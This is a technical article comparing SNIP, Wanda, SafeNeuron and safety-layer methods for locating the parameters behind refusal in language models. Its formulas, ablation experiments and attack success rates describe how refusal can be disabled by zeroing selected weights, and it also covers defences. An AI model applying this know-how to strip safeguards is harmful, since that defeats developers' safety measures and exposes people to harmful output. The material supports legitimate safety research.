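# Finding the parameters behind refusal: SNIP, Wanda, SafeNeuron and safety layers compared

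## What a safety region is and how one is judged

A safety region is a subset of a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to which researchers attribute the model's refusals of harmful requests. If this is right, a small share of several billion parameters makes the model refuse a request for help with fraud, for example, and someone who knew which ones could disable or protect them. SNIP and Wanda, two scoring rules from research on shrinking neural networks, score individual parameters. SafeNeuron scores whole rows and columns of parameters. The safety-layer method identifies a run of consecutive layers in the middle of the model. Researchers use the same terms for these different kinds of region, so a comparison has to start by defining the terms.

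### Refusal, and why people look for its location

Developers first train a language model to continue text, and at that stage it refuses almost nothing. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when harmful requests were put directly to three such base models, the attacks succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time. Models learn to refuse in later training, which *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as usually having two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers. In preference learning, they train it further on judgements about which answers people prefer, either through a separate reward model and reinforcement learning or, with less computation, by optimising on the preferences directly.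 People call the result an aligned model.

Safety training used to teach models either to comply fully with a harmful request or to refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* why OpenAI moved away from this approach with GPT-5. The newer training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, so the model may give a general answer where an older one would have refused. Refusal is therefore only one part of safety, but it is the part the search methods deal with, and researchers have mostly tested them on models from 2023 and 2024, before that change.

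Refusal is also easy to lose. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that adversarial prompts get round it and even harmless fine-tuning can undo it. This fragility led Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, to look for the smallest set of parameters that contribute only to safety. If that set were tiny, it might explain why refusal takes so little effort to break.

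The other main motive is to protect refusal during fine-tuning. If refusal depends on known parameters, a developer could freeze them while a customer fine-tunes the rest, but researchers disagree about whether this works.

By 2026 some researchers wanted to prevent refusal from being concentrated in a small part of a model. An attacker who has a model's weights can rank the components linked to refusal and delete them, and Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) train against this threat in *Mask2Shield*. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a related defence that finds the dominant safety neurons and suppresses them during training, which forces refusal to spread over more of the network. The search has to be repeated every fixed number of training steps because the old set becomes outdated as the weights change, so a safety region is at best a property of one version of a model.

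### Weights, neurons and layers

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each piece of text, or token, is represented by a vector of numbers that passes through the layers in turn. Transformers usually have roughly 32 to 80 layers, according to *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026). In the widely copied Llama design, each layer has two parts, which together contain seven large matrices.

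The first part, self-attention, lets a token draw on earlier ones. Three matrices turn the token's vector $x$ into a query $W_q x$, a key $W_k x$ and a value $W_v x$. The model compares the token's query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, converts the matches into shares that add up to one, and mixes the corresponding values in those shares. A fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_o$, maps the mixture back to the original size. The second part, the feed-forward network or MLP, works on each token separately:

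$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Here the up projection lengthens the vector, and the gate projection produces a second vector of that same length. The model applies a smooth nonlinear function (SiLU) to the second vector, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and uses the down projection to return the product to the original length. The model adds each part's output to its input, so every layer corrects a running vector.

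The methods differ in how large a piece of this machinery they score at once. A matrix with nine entries is enough to show the difference:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-1.0&0.5\\0.7&0.1&-0.3\\-0.4&0.9&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}-1.3\\0.6\\2.0\end{pmatrix}$$

| Unit | In the example | $Wx$ after setting the unit to zero | Numbers in one unit of Llama-2-7B | Method |
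|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | the entry −0.3 | (−1.3, 0.9, 2.0) | 1 | SNIP, Wanda |
| Neuron (a row) | the second row | (−1.3, 0, 2.0) | 4,096 in the query matrix | SafeNeuron |
| Neuron (a column) | the third column | (−1.8, 0.9, 1.4) | 4,096 in the query matrix | SafeNeuron |
| Layer | all of $W$ and the other six matrices | (0, 0, 0) | about 202 million | safety layers |

Zeroing one weight removes one input's contribution to one output. Zeroing a row sets an output to zero, and zeroing a column removes one input's contribution to every output. Finer units can pick out a region of any shape, but they require computing and ranking billions of scores. Coarse units are easier to handle but include many parameters that have nothing to do with refusal. A whole layer, for example, has 202 million parameters, and nobody supposes that they all serve refusal.

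### Names that clash

Papers disagree most about the word "neuron". Wei and colleagues use it for a single matrix entry, called a weight above, so their "safety-critical neurons" are scattered individual weights. Zhao and colleagues use it for a whole row or column, and the word has that meaning from here on. Chen and colleagues use it for one position in the stretched vector inside the MLP, just before the down projection. In the notation above, that position depends on one row of the gate matrix and one row of the up matrix, and it affects the rest of the model through one column of the down matrix. It is close to Zhao's neuron in the MLP but has no counterpart in self-attention. *NLSR*, by Yi, Zheng and colleagues, also calls its method "neuron-level", although the method selects entries in LoRA matrices, the small add-on matrices that are trained during fine-tuning in place of the model's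 own.

"Layer" is ambiguous too. Wei and colleagues often use it for a single matrix. So do Ichikawa and colleagues, who call the full unit of attention plus MLP a "block". Shen Li and three co-authors use "layer" for the full unit in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, the 2025 paper that the safety-layer method comes from.

From here on, "SafeNeuron" refers to the search method of Zhao and colleagues, whose paper also circulates as *Identifying and Tuning Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They themselves speak of "safety neurons" and of SN-Tune, a training procedure built on them. The label "SafeNeuron" for their search method comes from Li, Su and colleagues (2026), who compared four such methods in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* and likewise shortened the safety-layer method to "SafeLayer". *SafeNeuron*, by Wang, Liang and colleagues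 (2026), uses the name for a different method, which freezes the safety neurons during preference learning so that the remaining parameters have to learn refusal as well. Ying and colleagues also use "SafeNeuron" to mean this training method.

### How a search runs

Every search starts from an identification dataset, a collection of harmful requests with or without refusals attached. Wei and colleagues built theirs from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. They gave 420 instructions to Llama-2-7B-chat, kept the refusals, and held back another 100 instructions for testing. One version of the dataset contains the full refusals, and another contains only their opening words, which show that the model is refusing. Zhao and colleagues need no responses, because their score depends only on the model's internal activity as it processes the request. SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron then score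 each unit, and the units that pass a threshold form the region.

A unit can score high on harmful requests without being specific to harm, because refusing also takes ordinary language ability. To decline a request for a fraud scheme, a model must parse the sentence, recognise what fraud is, and produce a grammatical reply. Wei and colleagues therefore ran the same scoring on a utility dataset of harmless instructions and answers, taken from a public instruction-following collection after filtering out anything related to safety. Subtracting the units that rank high on this dataset from those that rank high on harmful requests leaves a utility-isolated region, which should contain the parameters that matter for refusing and few others.

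Finding and testing a safety region requires full access to a model's weights, because SNIP needs gradients, Wanda needs internal activations, and testing any region means altering parameters. Researchers have therefore tested the methods on open models, mostly with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, chosen partly for their extensive safety training. Li and colleagues tested models with 2 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families.

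### Ablation and attack success rate

A score is only a prediction about what a parameter does. Ablation tests that prediction directly by setting the chosen parameters to zero and checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. If the intact model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and the ablated model refuses 10, the ASR has risen from 2 to 90 percent.

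The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on how one recognises a refusal. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful when the response lacks the stock phrases of refusal. This test is easy to run and repeatable, but it also counts a success when the model is too damaged to write a sentence. Ying and colleagues deleted the top-ranked 10 percent of MLP channels (Chen's kind of neuron) from a small Llama model, and a second model that judged the results found none of the 313 outputs valid. Phrase matching would probably have scored most of these outputs as compliance. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of general ability. Wei and colleagues report average accuracy on six standard language tasks, and Zhao and colleagues use tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

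### Measuring whether two searches agree

When regions in the same model are identified from different datasets, intersection over union (IoU) measures their agreement. It is the number of components that all the regions share, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

$$\text{IoU}(S_0,\dots,S_{n-1})=\frac{|S_0\cap\dots\cap S_{n-1}|}{|S_0\cup\dots\cup S_{n-1}|}$$

If one dataset picks out components {1, 2, 3, 4} and a second picks out {3, 4, 5}, the two regions share two components and cover five between them, so their IoU is 2/5, or 0.4. Identical regions would score 1 and disjoint ones 0. If a third dataset picks out {2, 3, 5}, only component 3 is common to all three regions, and the IoU drops to 0.2. Adding a region can lower the IoU but never raise it, because the shared part can only shrink and the total can only grow. An IoU for ten regions is therefore not comparable with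 one for two. Wei and colleagues use the same ratio under the name Jaccard index, but they use it to compare a safety region with a utility region.

Subtracting the utility region can raise or lower the IoU. If general ability depends on component 3, the first two regions become {1, 2, 4} and {4, 5}, and the IoU falls to 0.25. If it depends on component 1 instead, they become {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, and the IoU rises to 0.5. A fall therefore means that components needed for general ability made up a larger share of the overlap than of the two regions combined.

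### Three criteria for a region

Li and colleagues noticed that the field had no shared standard for deciding whether a proposed region counts as a safety region. They borrowed one with three requirements from work on knowledge editing, where researchers try to change a single fact in a model without changing related facts.

*Reliability* requires that interfering with the region changes how the model responds to safety-related questions. Interfering can mean ablating the parameters, scaling them up or down, or freezing them while someone fine-tunes the model on harmful data. The model may become safer or more harmful. *Locality* requires that the same interference leaves unrelated abilities unchanged. Meeting both criteria is difficult because the parameters that score highest on harmful requests often serve general ability as well, which is why the subtraction step exists.

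Li and colleagues added the third criterion, *convergent identifiability*. If a region is a fact about the model, searching for it with different datasets of harmful requests should lead to the same parameters. Li and colleagues found that earlier work had tested reliability and locality to some extent but had not checked this criterion. Zhao, Shen Li, Yi and their respective co-authors had each used a single dataset, while Wei and colleagues had drawn several samples without comparing the resulting regions. When Li and colleagues tested SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron, the regions each method found with different datasets mostly had low or moderate overlap.

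The criterion is arguably too strict, since Li and colleagues require convergence even between datasets that cover entirely different kinds of harm. A model might refuse requests about drugs and requests about private data through partly different parameters, and the two sets would then fail the test even though both were real. Zhao and colleagues similarly report that the safety neurons they found with English requests differ largely from those they found with Thai or Italian ones. They treat this as a discovery about how refusal works, but under convergent identifiability it is evidence against a single region. Li and colleagues also allow for such readings, suggesting that the mechanism of refusal may be spread out and dependent on the input, that a region may exist with only a rough boundary, or that other neurons may take over when someone freezes the identified ones.

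The criterion may therefore be too strict for explaining a model, but it is hard to waive when the goal is protection, because a developer who freezes a region found with one set of harmful requests relies on that region to cover requests outside the set.

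## Scoring individual weights with SNIP and Wanda

SNIP and Wanda come from pruning, the practice of setting some of a network's weights to zero to save memory or computation. A pruning method gives every weight an importance score and discards the weights with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the size of the weight, on the reasoning that a weight close to zero contributes little.

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) prunes image classifiers before training, when the weights are still random and their size is unrelated to the task. It scores each weight by how strongly turning it down affects the loss, the number that training minimises. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) prunes models that are already trained and would take too much compute to retrain. Pruning by size works badly on such models. Removing the smaller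 half of LLaMA-7B's weights cut its mean accuracy on seven language tasks from 60 to 47 percent. Removing half the weights using the paper's own score, Wanda (from "weights and activations"), cut it to 54 percent.

Wei and colleagues computed the same two scores on refusals of harmful requests and took the highest-scoring weights as candidates for the safety region. The formulas are the same, but the scores now have to support a stronger conclusion. Pruning only requires the low scores to be right, whatever the high-scoring weights do, while finding a safety region requires a high score to mean that the weight helps to produce refusals.

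### SNIP: the change in loss

The loss here measures how unlikely the model finds a given refusal. For a harmful request paired with a refusal,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(x_{\text{response}} \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

If zeroing a weight raises this loss, the refusal has become less likely. The direct way to find such weights would be to zero each one in turn and recompute the loss, but for a model with 7 billion weights that means about 7 billion passes over the dataset. Lee and colleagues replaced the experiment with an estimate. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses anyway, gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in one forward and one backward pass. Following that slope in a straight line from the weight's current value down to zero gives

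$$\mathcal{L}(W_{ij}=0) - \mathcal{L}(W) \approx -W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

The SNIP score is the size of this estimated change:

$$I(W_{ij},x)=\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, zeroing it raises the loss by an estimated 0.1, which multiplies the probability of the refusal by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.9.

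Lee and colleagues wrote the score differently. They multiplied each weight by a switch that is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is removed, then took the derivative of the loss with respect to the switch. By the chain rule, this is the same product of weight and gradient, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows. The switch makes it clear why the gradient alone is not enough. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small fixed change in a weight, but removing a weight changes it by its full magnitude, which is greater for large weights.

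The score for a whole dataset is an average over examples, and Wei and colleagues take absolute values before averaging:

$$I(W)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\big|W\odot\nabla_W\mathcal{L}(x)\big|$$

Taking the absolute value before averaging keeps positive and negative values from cancelling. If the product is +0.1 on one refusal and −0.1 on another, averaging the signed values gives 0, as though the weight did nothing, while averaging the absolute values gives 0.1. Wei and colleagues took this step from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), which scored attention heads, the parallel units that make up self-attention, and found the absolute value crucial for this reason.

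In a trained network the cancellation would be nearly complete. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) point out in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* that training pushes the average gradient towards zero, so the signed average carries little information, but the spread around zero remains informative. If the signed values follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The refusals that Wei and colleagues used make the cancellation worse, because Llama-2-7B-chat wrote them itself. The gradient of this loss is exactly zero when averaged over all of a model's possible answers to a prompt, weighted by their probability.

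Taking absolute values solves that problem but loses the direction of the effect. If zeroing one weight would raise the loss on a refusal by 0.1 and zeroing another would lower it by 0.1, both score 0.1, even though only the first supports the refusal and the second works against it. Lee and colleagues could ignore direction because they were pruning before training, when a weight with a strong effect either way is worth keeping because training can still adjust it. That reason does not apply to a finished model, where a SNIP region can contain weights that make refusal less likely.

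Something similar happens with larger units. Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder self-attention heads of a translation model one at a time. Only eight removals caused a statistically significant change in translation quality, and four of those improved it.

Because the score has no sign, a low score means that removing the weight has little estimated effect on the loss in either direction. Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest safety scores, found that Llama-2-7B-chat became slightly more resistant to some attacks, and suggested that these weights may undermine safety. But a weight that undermined the refusals in the dataset would have a high score, because removing it would change the loss. The improvement more likely comes from the combined effect of removing many weights, or from those weights' effect on attack prompts outside the dataset.

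### Wanda: the change in a layer's output

Wanda starts from a more local question, which is how much the output of one matrix changes when one of its weights is zeroed. Output $i$ at token $t$ is the sum $\sum_j W_{ij}x_{jt}$, so zeroing $W_{ij}$ changes it by $W_{ij}x_{jt}$. Combining these changes over all tokens, as the square root of the sum of squares, gives the score:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t (W_{ij}x_{jt})^2}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

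Here $X_j$ is the list of values that input $j$ takes across the tokens, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is its norm, which measures the input's overall strength. For a single weight, this formula is exact and doesn't rely on a linear approximation.

Sun and colleagues motivate the second factor with an example of an output with two inputs, 50 and 1, whose weights are 0.1 and 0.5. Pruning by weight size removes the weight of 0.1, which contributes 5 to the output, and keeps the weight of 0.5, which contributes only 0.5. Inputs this uneven are normal in large language models. In models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few positions in the running vector hold values about 100 times larger than typical, and setting those values to zero badly damages the model's predictions.

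Wanda needs no gradient. It gets the input norms from one forward pass over the text, then computes the scores by multiplication. The drawback is that the scores don't depend on the loss, so refusal affects them only through the input norms recorded while the model processes refusal text.

The score is no longer exact when several weights in a row go at once. If $R$ is the set of removed weights in row $i$, the squared change in the output is

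$$\Big\lVert\sum_{j\in R}W_{ij}X_j\Big\rVert^2=\sum_{j\in R}\big(|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert\big)^2+\sum_{\substack{j,k\in R\\ j\neq k}}W_{ij}W_{ik}\,X_j\!\cdot\! X_k$$

The first sum consists of squared Wanda scores. The second, which Wanda ignores, covers inputs that rise and fall together. Sun and colleagues also derive the Wanda score from SparseGPT, an earlier pruning method that takes these relations between inputs into account and needs more computation. Dropping the relations and a small stabilising constant from SparseGPT's formula leaves the square of the Wanda score.

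The two scores have more in common than their definitions suggest. For a matrix that multiplies its input, the gradient is itself a sum over tokens, $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W_{ij}=\sum_t\delta_{it}x_{jt}$, where $\delta_{it}$ is the sensitivity of the loss to output $i$ at token $t$. On one example, then:

$$\text{SNIP}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\Big|\sum_t\delta_{it}\,x_{jt}\Big|,\qquad \text{Wanda}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\sqrt{\sum_t x_{jt}^2}$$

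Both scores depend on the size of the weight and the strength of its input. SNIP also depends on how much a change in the weight's output would raise or lower the probability of the refusal, and opposite effects at different tokens cancel. A weight with a strong input can therefore score high on Wanda but close to zero on SNIP if its output doesn't affect how the model answers.

### From scores to a region

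To compute either score, Wei and colleagues drew 128 pairs of request and refusal from a pool of 7,220. They used two versions of the data, one with complete refusals, averaging 176 tokens per pair, and one with only the opening words, averaging 49. Removing the regions found with each version gave a similar trade-off between lost refusals and lost accuracy, so the opening words seem to be enough to find these regions. Li and colleagues used the short version in their comparison.

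Wei and colleagues compute Wanda's input norms from the response tokens alone, because they want to know what contributes to the answer. SNIP's loss also covers only the response, but its gradient flows back through self-attention to the prompt's tokens, so a weight's SNIP score can reflect what it does while the model processes the request. If the model recognises a request as harmful at that stage, which seems likely, this version of Wanda does not count what the weights contribute to recognising it.

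The pruning code works through the model one layer at a time. It prunes the layer's seven matrices, recomputes the layer's output, and passes the result to the next layer. The inputs used to compute a later layer's Wanda scores therefore reflect the pruning of earlier layers. A typical run on Llama-2-7B-chat took 0.2 hours on one A100 GPU.

The next step is to rank the weights, and Wei and colleagues rank each one only against the others in its row, that is, against the weights that feed the same output. They adopted this from Sun and colleagues, who found that it pruned language models better than ranking across a whole matrix. The same change brought no such gain in image classifiers. Writing $I^s$ for the scores on refusals, the top safety weights are

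$$S^s(q)=\{(i,j)\mid I^s_{ij}\text{ is in the top }q\%\text{ of row }i\}$$

Each row of the query matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 weights, so at $q=1$ it contributes about 41, regardless of how much refusal depends on that row. The ranking therefore spreads the region evenly over the model at this stage, and we can't infer from the region's location where refusal happens.

Any unevenness comes from the subtraction that follows. The same scoring on the utility dataset gives a set $S^u(p)$ of top utility weights, and the utility-isolated region is the set difference

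$$S(p,q)=S^s(q)-S^u(p)$$

Raising $q$ admits more safety weights, and raising $p$ removes more of them. With both at 1 percent on Llama-2-7B-chat, 0.63 percent of the weights remain, so more than a third of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. Wei and colleagues tried values of $p$ and $q$ from 0.1 to 90 and compared the pruned models on refusal and accuracy. They did this only with SNIP, which had worked slightly better than Wanda in their early experiments.

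Set difference keeps or drops each weight using two hard cutoffs, ignoring how far apart its safety and utility ranks are. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both 5. A weight in the top 4.9 percent for safety and the top 5.1 percent for utility stays in the region, although its two ranks are almost the same. A weight in the top 0.1 percent for safety and the top 4.9 percent for utility drops out, although it ranks much higher for safety. The problem is worse with Wanda because the size of a weight contributes equally to both scores. Large weights tend to rank near the top of both lists and get removed, which leaves weights near a cutoff and weights whose inputs differ strongly between the datasets.

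Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, tested a graded alternative to set difference. They were looking for weights that make models lie when instructed to, so their result applies to refusal only by analogy. Their rule multiplies the size of each weight by a weighted difference between its input's strength under instructions to lie and under instructions to tell the truth. In their main setting, this difference is positive only if the input is more than about 2.7 times as strong under the instruction to lie. The two methods selected almost entirely different weights, with an overlap (IoU) of at most 0.04. In a matched comparison, editing the weights chosen by the graded rule raised the rate of honest answers by 13.6 percentage points more than editing those chosen by set difference. The low overlap is the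 more important result here because both methods used the same base score and kind of data, and differed only in how they compared the two conditions.

### One row, worked through

An invented example with four weights from one row shows how the two scores change with the data. One identification dataset contains refusals of requests about fraud, the other contains refusals of requests about drugs, and a utility dataset contains harmless instructions. Each cell gives the size of the weight times the norm of its input, and the two highest of the four scores for each dataset are in bold.

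| Weight | Wanda, fraud | Wanda, drugs | Wanda, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 2.0 = **1.60** | 0.8 × 2.5 = **2.00** | 0.8 × 2.2 = **1.76** |
| −0.5 | 0.5 × 3.0 = **1.50** | 0.5 × 2.4 = **1.20** | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60 | 0.3 × 2.6 = 0.78 | 0.3 × 2.5 = **0.75** |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 4.0 = 0.40 | 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30 |

For SNIP, the second factor is the average absolute gradient, given here in thousandths.

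| Weight | SNIP, fraud | SNIP, drugs | SNIP, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 40 = **32** | 0.8 × 30 = **24** |
| −0.5 | 0.5 × 50 = **25** | 0.5 × 30 = **15** | 0.5 × 10 = **5** |
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 100 = **10** | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |

Wanda selects 0.8 and −0.5 on both sets of refusals, so its IoU is 1. SNIP selects −0.5 and 0.1 on the fraud refusals but 0.8 and −0.5 on the drug refusals. SNIP's two selections share one weight out of three, so its IoU is 1/3.

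The size of the weight is fixed in both scores, so the difference must come from the other factor, which is the input norm in Wanda and the gradient in SNIP. An input norm adds up squares, which cannot cancel, and an input that is strong on one set of refusals is usually strong on another. For the weight of 0.1 to overtake −0.5 on the fraud refusals, the norm of its input would have to rise from 4 to more than 15. The gradient is a sum of positive and negative terms that depend on what the loss is sensitive to at each token, and it can easily shrink to a tenth when the requests change. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues measured more overlap between datasets for Wanda than for SNIP. Wanda's stability has little to do with refusal, though, since weight sizes and unusually strong inputs would also keep much of the ranking the same on harmless text.

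Wanda's top utility weights are 0.8 and 0.3. Subtracting them leaves −0.5 as the utility-isolated region on both sets of refusals. SNIP's top utility weights are 0.8 and −0.5, and subtracting them leaves 0.1 on the fraud refusals and nothing on the drug refusals.

### What the scores assume

Both scores treat weights as if they acted independently. Molchanov and colleagues state this assumption for their own, closely related score and concede that parameters depend on one another. To account for this, they removed one unit at a time, trained the network a little further after each removal, and scored everything again. A SNIP or Wanda region at $q=1$ contains about 65 million weights of Llama-2-7B, selected without retraining or rescoring between removals.

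Scoring weights one at a time can miss redundant ones. If either of two weights is enough to trigger a refusal, removing one changes nothing, so both score low even though removing both would stop the refusal. There is some evidence that the effects of a model's parts on refusal do not simply add up. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied parts of aligned models into their unaligned base models. Adding more aligned blocks often failed to produce more refusals, and some selections of MLP blocks worked better than all the MLP blocks together. These blocks are far larger than single weights, but they are made of weights, so the finding counts against simply adding up the effects of individual weights.

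This assumption does more harm in a search for a safety region than in pruning, because pruning removes the weights with low scores, while a safety region consists of those with high scores. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) notes, for attention heads, that the sum of such scores is an upper limit on the estimated change in loss when the whole group is removed. If the sum is low, removing the group should change the loss little, provided the linear estimate is accurate. A high sum doesn't guarantee a large change, because the individual effects may cancel. The same holds for Wanda's scores and the change in a layer's output.

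Wei and colleagues' third method, ActSVD, takes the relations between inputs into account. It applies a singular value decomposition to a matrix's outputs on refusals to find the few directions that account for most of the output, and it removes directions instead of individual weights. To separate safety from utility, it uses only the part of the safety directions that is perpendicular to the utility directions.

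SNIP also depends on the straight-line estimate. A slope predicts the effect of small changes, but zeroing a weight changes it by 100 percent. The error is probably small for one weight among billions, but it can grow when millions are zeroed together. Molchanov and colleagues left out the correction term mainly because it took a lot of computation, and partly because the ReLU function in their networks tends to keep it small. Llama models use the smooth SiLU function, so the second reason does not directly apply to them.

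The slope is also least informative where the model is most certain. If an aligned model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.999, the loss at that word is almost flat, so the weights behind the decision to refuse get small gradients from it. Words the model is less certain about contribute more to the score, and in a refusal these may be choices of phrasing, such as "illegal" or "unethical", that come after the decision.

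*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026) makes two further objections to SNIP. The first is that SNIP assumes each weight changes in proportion to its own size. This is exactly right for ablation, where a weight of 0.5 is set to zero and so changes by 0.5, so the objection applies only to other kinds of change, such as fine-tuning or added noise. The second, more serious objection is that SNIP's loss measures how likely the model is to produce one particular text, and a model can become less likely to produce that text while still refusing in different words.

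The proposed replacement, Expected Safety Impact, has the model write its own answers and uses a second model to rate how safe they are. Each weight's score is the slope of that safety rating with respect to the weight, multiplied by an estimate of how much the weight typically varies. Adding random noise to the top 1 percent of weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the ASR to 59 percent when the weights were chosen by the new score and to 38 percent when they were chosen by SNIP. SNIP's proportional assumption is wrong for random noise, so the test does not show how much of the gain comes from the better measure of safety.

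Wanda avoids SNIP's straight-line estimate but assumes that weights with a large effect on a matrix's output are important for refusal. Later layers can shrink a large change or amplify a small one. For example, the very strong inputs that Sun and colleagues describe raise the ranking of the weights they multiply, whatever the text is about. Subtracting the utility weights should remove many of these, so Wanda's result depends heavily on the utility dataset and on $p$.

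Finally, both methods assume that refusal text isolates safety. A typical refusal is also short, apologetic, first-person English, so weights that help produce this style score high along with any that respond to harm. Subtraction removes the style weights only if the same style appears in the utility dataset. Wei and colleagues filtered that dataset by searching for sensitive phrases, which probably removed many apologies too, so weights that help produce a refusal's tone could remain in the utility-isolated region. Including harmless refusals in the utility dataset, such as a model explaining that it cannot open an attachment, would help separate style from safety.

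## Scoring whole neurons with SafeNeuron

To find a region with SafeNeuron, Zhao and colleagues run harmful requests through a model without answers attached and keep the neurons that matter for every request. Leaving out the answers keeps the region from reflecting the apologetic style of refusals. But much of what a model does with a harmful request has nothing to do with harm, because the request is also an ordinary sentence.

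SafeNeuron's scoring rule comes from research on languages. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran text in one language through a model and selected the neurons that mattered for every document. Switching off these neurons, about 0.13 percent of the total, left two models unable to summarise text in French, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. SafeNeuron (2025) uses nearly the same formulas but replaces the text in one language with harmful requests. The formulas are not specific to safety, so the selected neurons form a safety region only because of the choice of identification dataset.

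### From one neuron to a region

A neuron's importance for a request $x$ is the distance that its layer's output moves when all the neuron's weights are set to zero:

$$\text{Imp}(N\mid x)=\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x)-h(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the output of the layer that contains neuron $N$, and $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is the same output with the neuron switched off. The neuron is active for the request if its importance reaches a preset threshold $\epsilon$:

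$$A(x)=\{N\mid \text{Imp}(N\mid x)\geq\epsilon\}$$

A safety neuron is active for every request in the identification dataset $X$:

$$N_{\text{safe}}=\bigcap_{x\in X}A(x)$$

The score has no sign, so a neuron that pushes the model towards complying gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard towards refusing. Like Wanda's score, it doesn't measure how the change affects later layers.

### Scoring all neurons at once

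Applying this definition directly would take a long time. Llama-2-7B has about 745,000 neurons to switch off, counting its query, key and value outputs and its MLP positions, so 200 requests would require recomputing a layer about 149 million times. Zhao and colleagues instead use shortcuts that compute the scores in a single pass per request.

The shortcut for the MLP is exact. Let $u=\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x)$ be the lengthened vector just before the down projection. The MLP's output is then a sum with one term per position, $\sum_k u_k\,W_{\text{down}}[:,k]$. Zeroing row $k$ of the up matrix makes $u_k$ zero and removes exactly one term, and nothing else in the layer comes after it. Over all tokens $t$ of the request, the size of the removed term is

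$$\text{Imp}(k\mid x)=\lVert W_{\text{down}}[:,k]\rVert_2\cdot\sqrt{\sum_t u_{kt}^2}$$

Zeroing column $k$ of the down matrix removes the same term, so the up row and the down column always get the same score.

For neuron $k$ in the MLP, the SafeNeuron score equals the square root of the sum of the squared Wanda scores in column $k$ of the down matrix, provided both methods use the same tokens. SafeNeuron therefore has the same bias as Wanda towards strong activations and large weights.

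Self-attention is harder because queries and keys pass through the softmax, the function that turns matches between tokens into shares. Let $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, with one row per token. Switching off query neuron $k$ removes the product $\Delta_k=Q_{:,k}K_{:,k}^{\top}$ from the table of matches. The method then measures how much the shares change:

$$\text{Imp}(k\mid x)\approx\left\lVert\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}-\Delta_k}{\sqrt d}\right)-\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\right\rVert_2$$

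where $d$ is the length of a query. Key neuron $k$ gets the same score, because switching it off removes the same product. (One line in the appendix of the 2025 paper has the sign of $\Delta_k$ reversed, but the 2024 paper has it right.)

This is an approximation because the attention shares are only an intermediate step in computing the layer's output. Zhao and colleagues justify it by saying that larger changes in attention go with larger changes in the output, but that need not hold for a particular neuron. Suppose that switching off a neuron moves a token's shares from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5. If the two tokens it attends to have the same value vector, the output doesn't change, yet the neuron still gets a score of about 0.14. If the value vectors are large and very different, the output changes a lot, but the score is the same.

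Values enter after the softmax, so the method scores value neurons with the MLP formula. The formula is also less exact here than for the MLP, because a change in the mixture of values still passes through the output matrix and then the MLP of the same layer.

### Threshold or fixed number

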